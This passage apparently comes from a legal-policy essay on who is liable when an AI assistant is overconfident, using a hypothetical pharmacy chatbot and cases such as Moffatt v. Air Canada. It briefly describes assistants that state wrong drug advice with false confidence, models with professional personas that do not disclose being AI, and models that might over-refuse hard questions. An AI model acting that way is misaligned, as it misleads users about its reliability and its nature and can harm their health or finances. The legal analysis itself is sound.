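The laboratory in the pharmacy case is the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53 requires it to give the chain enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. An annex to the Act lists what this information must cover. The list is mostly technical and doesn't specifically include calibration on drug questions.

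A laboratory whose model is among the most advanced must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. But the code of practice that most of these companies have signed concentrates on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so the Commission is unlikely to look into an assistant that is overconfident about painkillers.

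The pharmacy chain is the assistant's provider, because it built the assistant and offers it under its own name, and also a deployer, because it uses the assistant in its business. It already has to ensure that customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. If it gives the assistant the persona of a pharmacist, a notice on the screen would be safer than relying on the model to tell them, since Diep found that models with a professional persona often didn't disclose that they were AI.

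The chain will also have a duty of accuracy, but only if the assistant is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients by urgency but not answering questions in a pharmacy. The assistant could still be high-risk as a medical device. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device when its maker intends it for that medical purpose. An assistant that asks a customer which medicines she takes and tells her whether she can add another does something very similar. It would probably need outside certification under the existing rules on medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the AI Act's postponed deadlines for AI in regulated products cover medical devices, so Article 15 would apply to the assistant from August 2028.

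The classification depends on how the chain intends the assistant to be used, as shown by its instructions and advertising. The chain may avoid the stricter rules by describing the assistant as a source of general information, even though customers will ask it the same questions. This gives the chain an incentive to promise little, although a court might not accept that description if the website invites people to check their medicines.

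The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. These duties include the reports a pharmacy ought to send to the laboratory anyway. They don't expressly require the pharmacy to test the system on its own customers' questions before using it, which is the best way to discover whether the assistant is overconfident about drug interactions.

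The test organisation has no duties under the Act, so it does not breach the Act by designing a ranking that rewards guessing. Article 15 mentions benchmarks only where it covers the Commission's role in encouraging their development.

If the chain turned its assistant into an agent that could also reorder a customer's medicines, accuracy would become a less useful standard, because the agent could answer every question correctly and still order the wrong medicine after a long series of steps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures suit systems that produce single outputs, and that robustness comes closest to what matters for agents. They also doubt that duties to pass on information will solve the problem of many hands, because agents widen the gap between what a model's maker knows and what the businesses using it know.

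### Who pays

Someone injured by the assistant may be able to get compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have to write it into their national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even if customers use it over the internet. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

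A manufacturer is liable for death, injury, property damage and some data loss if its product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured person doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. This partly fills the gap that Matthias described, because a company may have to pay even if nobody deserves blame.

The directive also covers makers of components. If the chain is the manufacturer of the assistant, the laboratory's model is a component, and the laboratory is liable too if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. If the model had no defect and only the chain's instruction to sound confident made the assistant dangerous, the chain alone would be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

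When two companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose the customer loses €9,000, and a court would attribute two thirds of the loss to the laboratory and one third to the chain. She can still claim the full €9,000 from the chain, which can then try to recover €6,000 from the laboratory. If the laboratory has gone bankrupt, the chain bears the whole loss.

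Joint liability differs from a joint duty because each company owes the customer the entire amount until someone has paid it, whereas a joint duty may not specify what either company must do. It is closer in form to the universal reading, though it concerns paying after an injury rather than preventing one. Each company also has a reason to find out what the other is doing, since it may have to pay for the other's mistakes.

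The companies could argue, however, that the assistant's answer about the painkiller was only information, and the new directive excludes information as such. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021), where a reader suffered a skin reaction after a newspaper's health tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product.

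The best reply is to base the claim on the assistant's tendency to sound sure when it is often wrong. Unlike a newspaper printing a tip that somebody wrote, the assistant is software that produces its own answers, and this tendency is a feature of how it works. A test showing that its "80% sure" answers about drug interactions are right only 65% of the time would be better evidence of a defect than one false sentence. Nobody knows yet whether courts will accept this reasoning.

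The directive allows a manufacturer to defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may exclude this defence. The defence would be hard to use for miscalibration, because a pharmacist can detect it by asking a hundred questions.

A manufacturer also can't use a contract term to escape liability to an injured person. So the laboratory's statement that its model isn't for medical use would have less effect here than under Article 25, though a court might consider it when deciding what safety people could expect.

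### A chatbot's words in court

Most countries also hold people liable for carelessness, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this to a deployer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website correctly said he couldn't apply afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt brought a claim.

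The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Under this decision, a business can't pass its duty on to its AI system, but the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether any company that supplied the chatbot was also at fault.

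By the same reasoning, the pharmacy chain would have a duty to its customers to take reasonable care over what the assistant tells them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unpredictability of a particular mistake is no excuse, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. It cites cases such as *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim even though the explosion was unexpected, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. Similarly, harm from a dangerous combination of drugs is a foreseeable result of letting an untested assistant discuss medicines.

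In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. Walters's claim failed for several independent reasons. The journalist hadn't believed the statement. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms warned users about errors. Walters also didn't show that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable company would, and he had suffered no loss.

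The two cases are hard to compare, because in one a passenger lost money by relying on a chatbot, while in the other the journalist was never deceived. But they suggest that a developer can protect itself with warnings more easily than a business that invites customers to rely on its answers. Protecting developers this way is reasonable where users read the warnings and take them seriously. It works less well in the pharmacy, where the chain told the assistant to sound confident and the customer never saw the laboratory's terms. The court's approach to carelessness could also change as methods improve. If other developers train their models to state their confidence accurately, a laboratory that doesn't may fall below the standard of a reasonable company.

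A newer case concerns what developers owe before any deployer is involved. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If a court agreed, a developer would owe duties to people who had never used its products, and it couldn't pass those duties on to a customer. California also alleges that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading, a claim about the company's honesty rather than its models'.

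### American rules for buying and checking AI

The US government has set a truthfulness requirement for the AI it buys. Under a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This comes unusually close to requiring both truthfulness and calibration.

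The order turns a requirement about what models must be like into duties for two parties. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts, and sellers must then comply or risk losing the contract and paying the cost of removing the model. December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office tells agencies to ask sellers for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers. These rules don't bind the laboratory when it sells to a pharmacy chain, but if it sells the same model to the government, the chain's customers may benefit from the work it does to comply.

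Lawmakers in several states have considered giving outside evaluators a larger role, in bills such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. An early version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against personal injury claims. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

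Of the two California proposals, AB 1405 would give auditors duties of their own, whereas the early SB 813 would have let evaluators' certificates reduce what developers owe. Under that version, the customer might have lost her claim against the laboratory because a lenient organisation had mistakenly certified its model. Such a defence would be fair only if she could claim against the certifier instead, or if the certificate covered the use that injured her.

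### Harms that no rule reaches

Some of the gaps are temporary. For example, a company with an inaccurate high-risk system will have a duty to correct it once Article 15 applies. Other gaps will remain even when every current EU rule is in force.

One gap in the law is overconfidence that causes no physical injury. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a cheap medicine won't work for her, and she pays €40 for another, she can't recover the money under the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't cover purely financial losses. She could try a claim like Moffatt's, but few people would go to a tribunal over €40. If the assistant does this to 10,000 customers, they lose €400,000 in total, and perhaps none of them complains.

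The AI Act doesn't count someone who uses a system privately as a deployer, and the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a hobbyist makes a downloaded model worse calibrated and gives it away, a person who relies on it may have no claim under either law.

The third concerns harm to the public as a whole, such as a gradual loss of reliable information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that companies overlook such harms. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. The paper compares 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies responsible made before and after them. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms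 to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. In half of all the incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after.

Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because harms to society fall on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account and investors have little to fear. The figures are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, although a person who checked samples largely agreed with the results. The comparison covers only companies that file with the US regulator. Still, the explanation fits the medicine example, where losses too small for anyone to pursue add up to a large one.

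EU law won't make many of these incidents public either, because providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A pharmacy chain choosing a model may not learn how that model has failed elsewhere.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new duty to cover harms of this kind. The duty targets what they call "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain subtle mistakes, misleading references or one-sided information. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a "bullshitter", unlike a liar, doesn't care what the truth is. They argue that developers have built language models to be convincing and helpful, and that the models' answers are true only incidentally.

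Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth and found few. Most apply to particular sectors, professions or state institutions, and they are often vague. A scientist who publishes a false claim from a chatbot may break the rules of her profession, but the company that made the chatbot is not bound by any such rules. The duties therefore tend to bind people who use AI rather than the companies that provide it. Wachter and colleagues also examined a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn.

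The most promising model they found is a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions that its search box added to a person's name, even though software had generated them from other people's searches. However, the court required Google to act only once it knew about a violation, not to check every suggestion in advance. That rule works for a man who sees a false claim beside his own name and complains, but it works badly for subtle mistakes about medicines, because the people who believe them don't know there is anything to report.

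Wachter and colleagues want a broader duty that applies even if no one has complained. Providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial applications built on them, would have to use open and democratic processes to reduce careless speech, align their systems with reliable sources, and draw on a wide range of those sources. The duty would cover all these providers, so in the pharmacy case it would bind both the laboratory and the chain, but each would only have to do its part.

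A duty that includes calibration is more achievable than their account suggests. They hold that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but base models often assign well-calibrated probabilities, and Damani and colleagues trained a small model to state its confidence much more accurately.

One objection to a legal duty of truth is that it would restrict free expression. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and most of the justices rejected the view that false statements have no constitutional protection. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as such at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies. Even if the law allowed a duty of truth, companies might respond by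 making their models refuse difficult questions, and users would lose true answers as well as false ones.

European lawmakers have more freedom to restrict speech, but they must justify the restrictions. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they defend the new ban on sexual images as a justified interference with free expression, partly because the ban is narrow. They couldn't use that defence for a duty covering every factual statement on every subject.

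A second objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers oversimplify truth when they treat it as agreement with training data, and that there is no complete, widely accepted body of knowledge to use instead. Asking for several sources helps with a disputed period of history, but could make answers worse where one source is right and the others are wrong. Governments may also define truth to suit themselves. The American order that calls for truth-seeking models also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models shouldn't favour. The order's supporters and opponents disagree about whether this is neutral or itself a political view.

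A duty of calibration avoids much of both problems. It lets a model give any answer, as long as it doesn't express more confidence than its record supports. Someone still has to judge whether the answers are correct, but a legislature could limit the duty to subjects where a recognised body already publishes the correct answers, as medicines regulators do for known drug interactions. It could divide the duty between providers and deployers, as the ban on sexual images does. A provider would break the law by marketing a system for questions about medicines if the system were foreseeably and reproducibly overconfident about them and had no reasonable safeguards. A deployer would break it by instructing the system to hide its uncertainty.

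Under such a law, the laboratory would have to test its model on drug interactions before selling it to pharmacies, and the pharmacy chain couldn't instruct the assistant to present uncertain answers as certain. The law wouldn't cover disputed questions of history or politics, where there is no agreed way to grade answers. These are among the subjects where Wachter and colleagues most fear that careless speech will gradually damage what people know.
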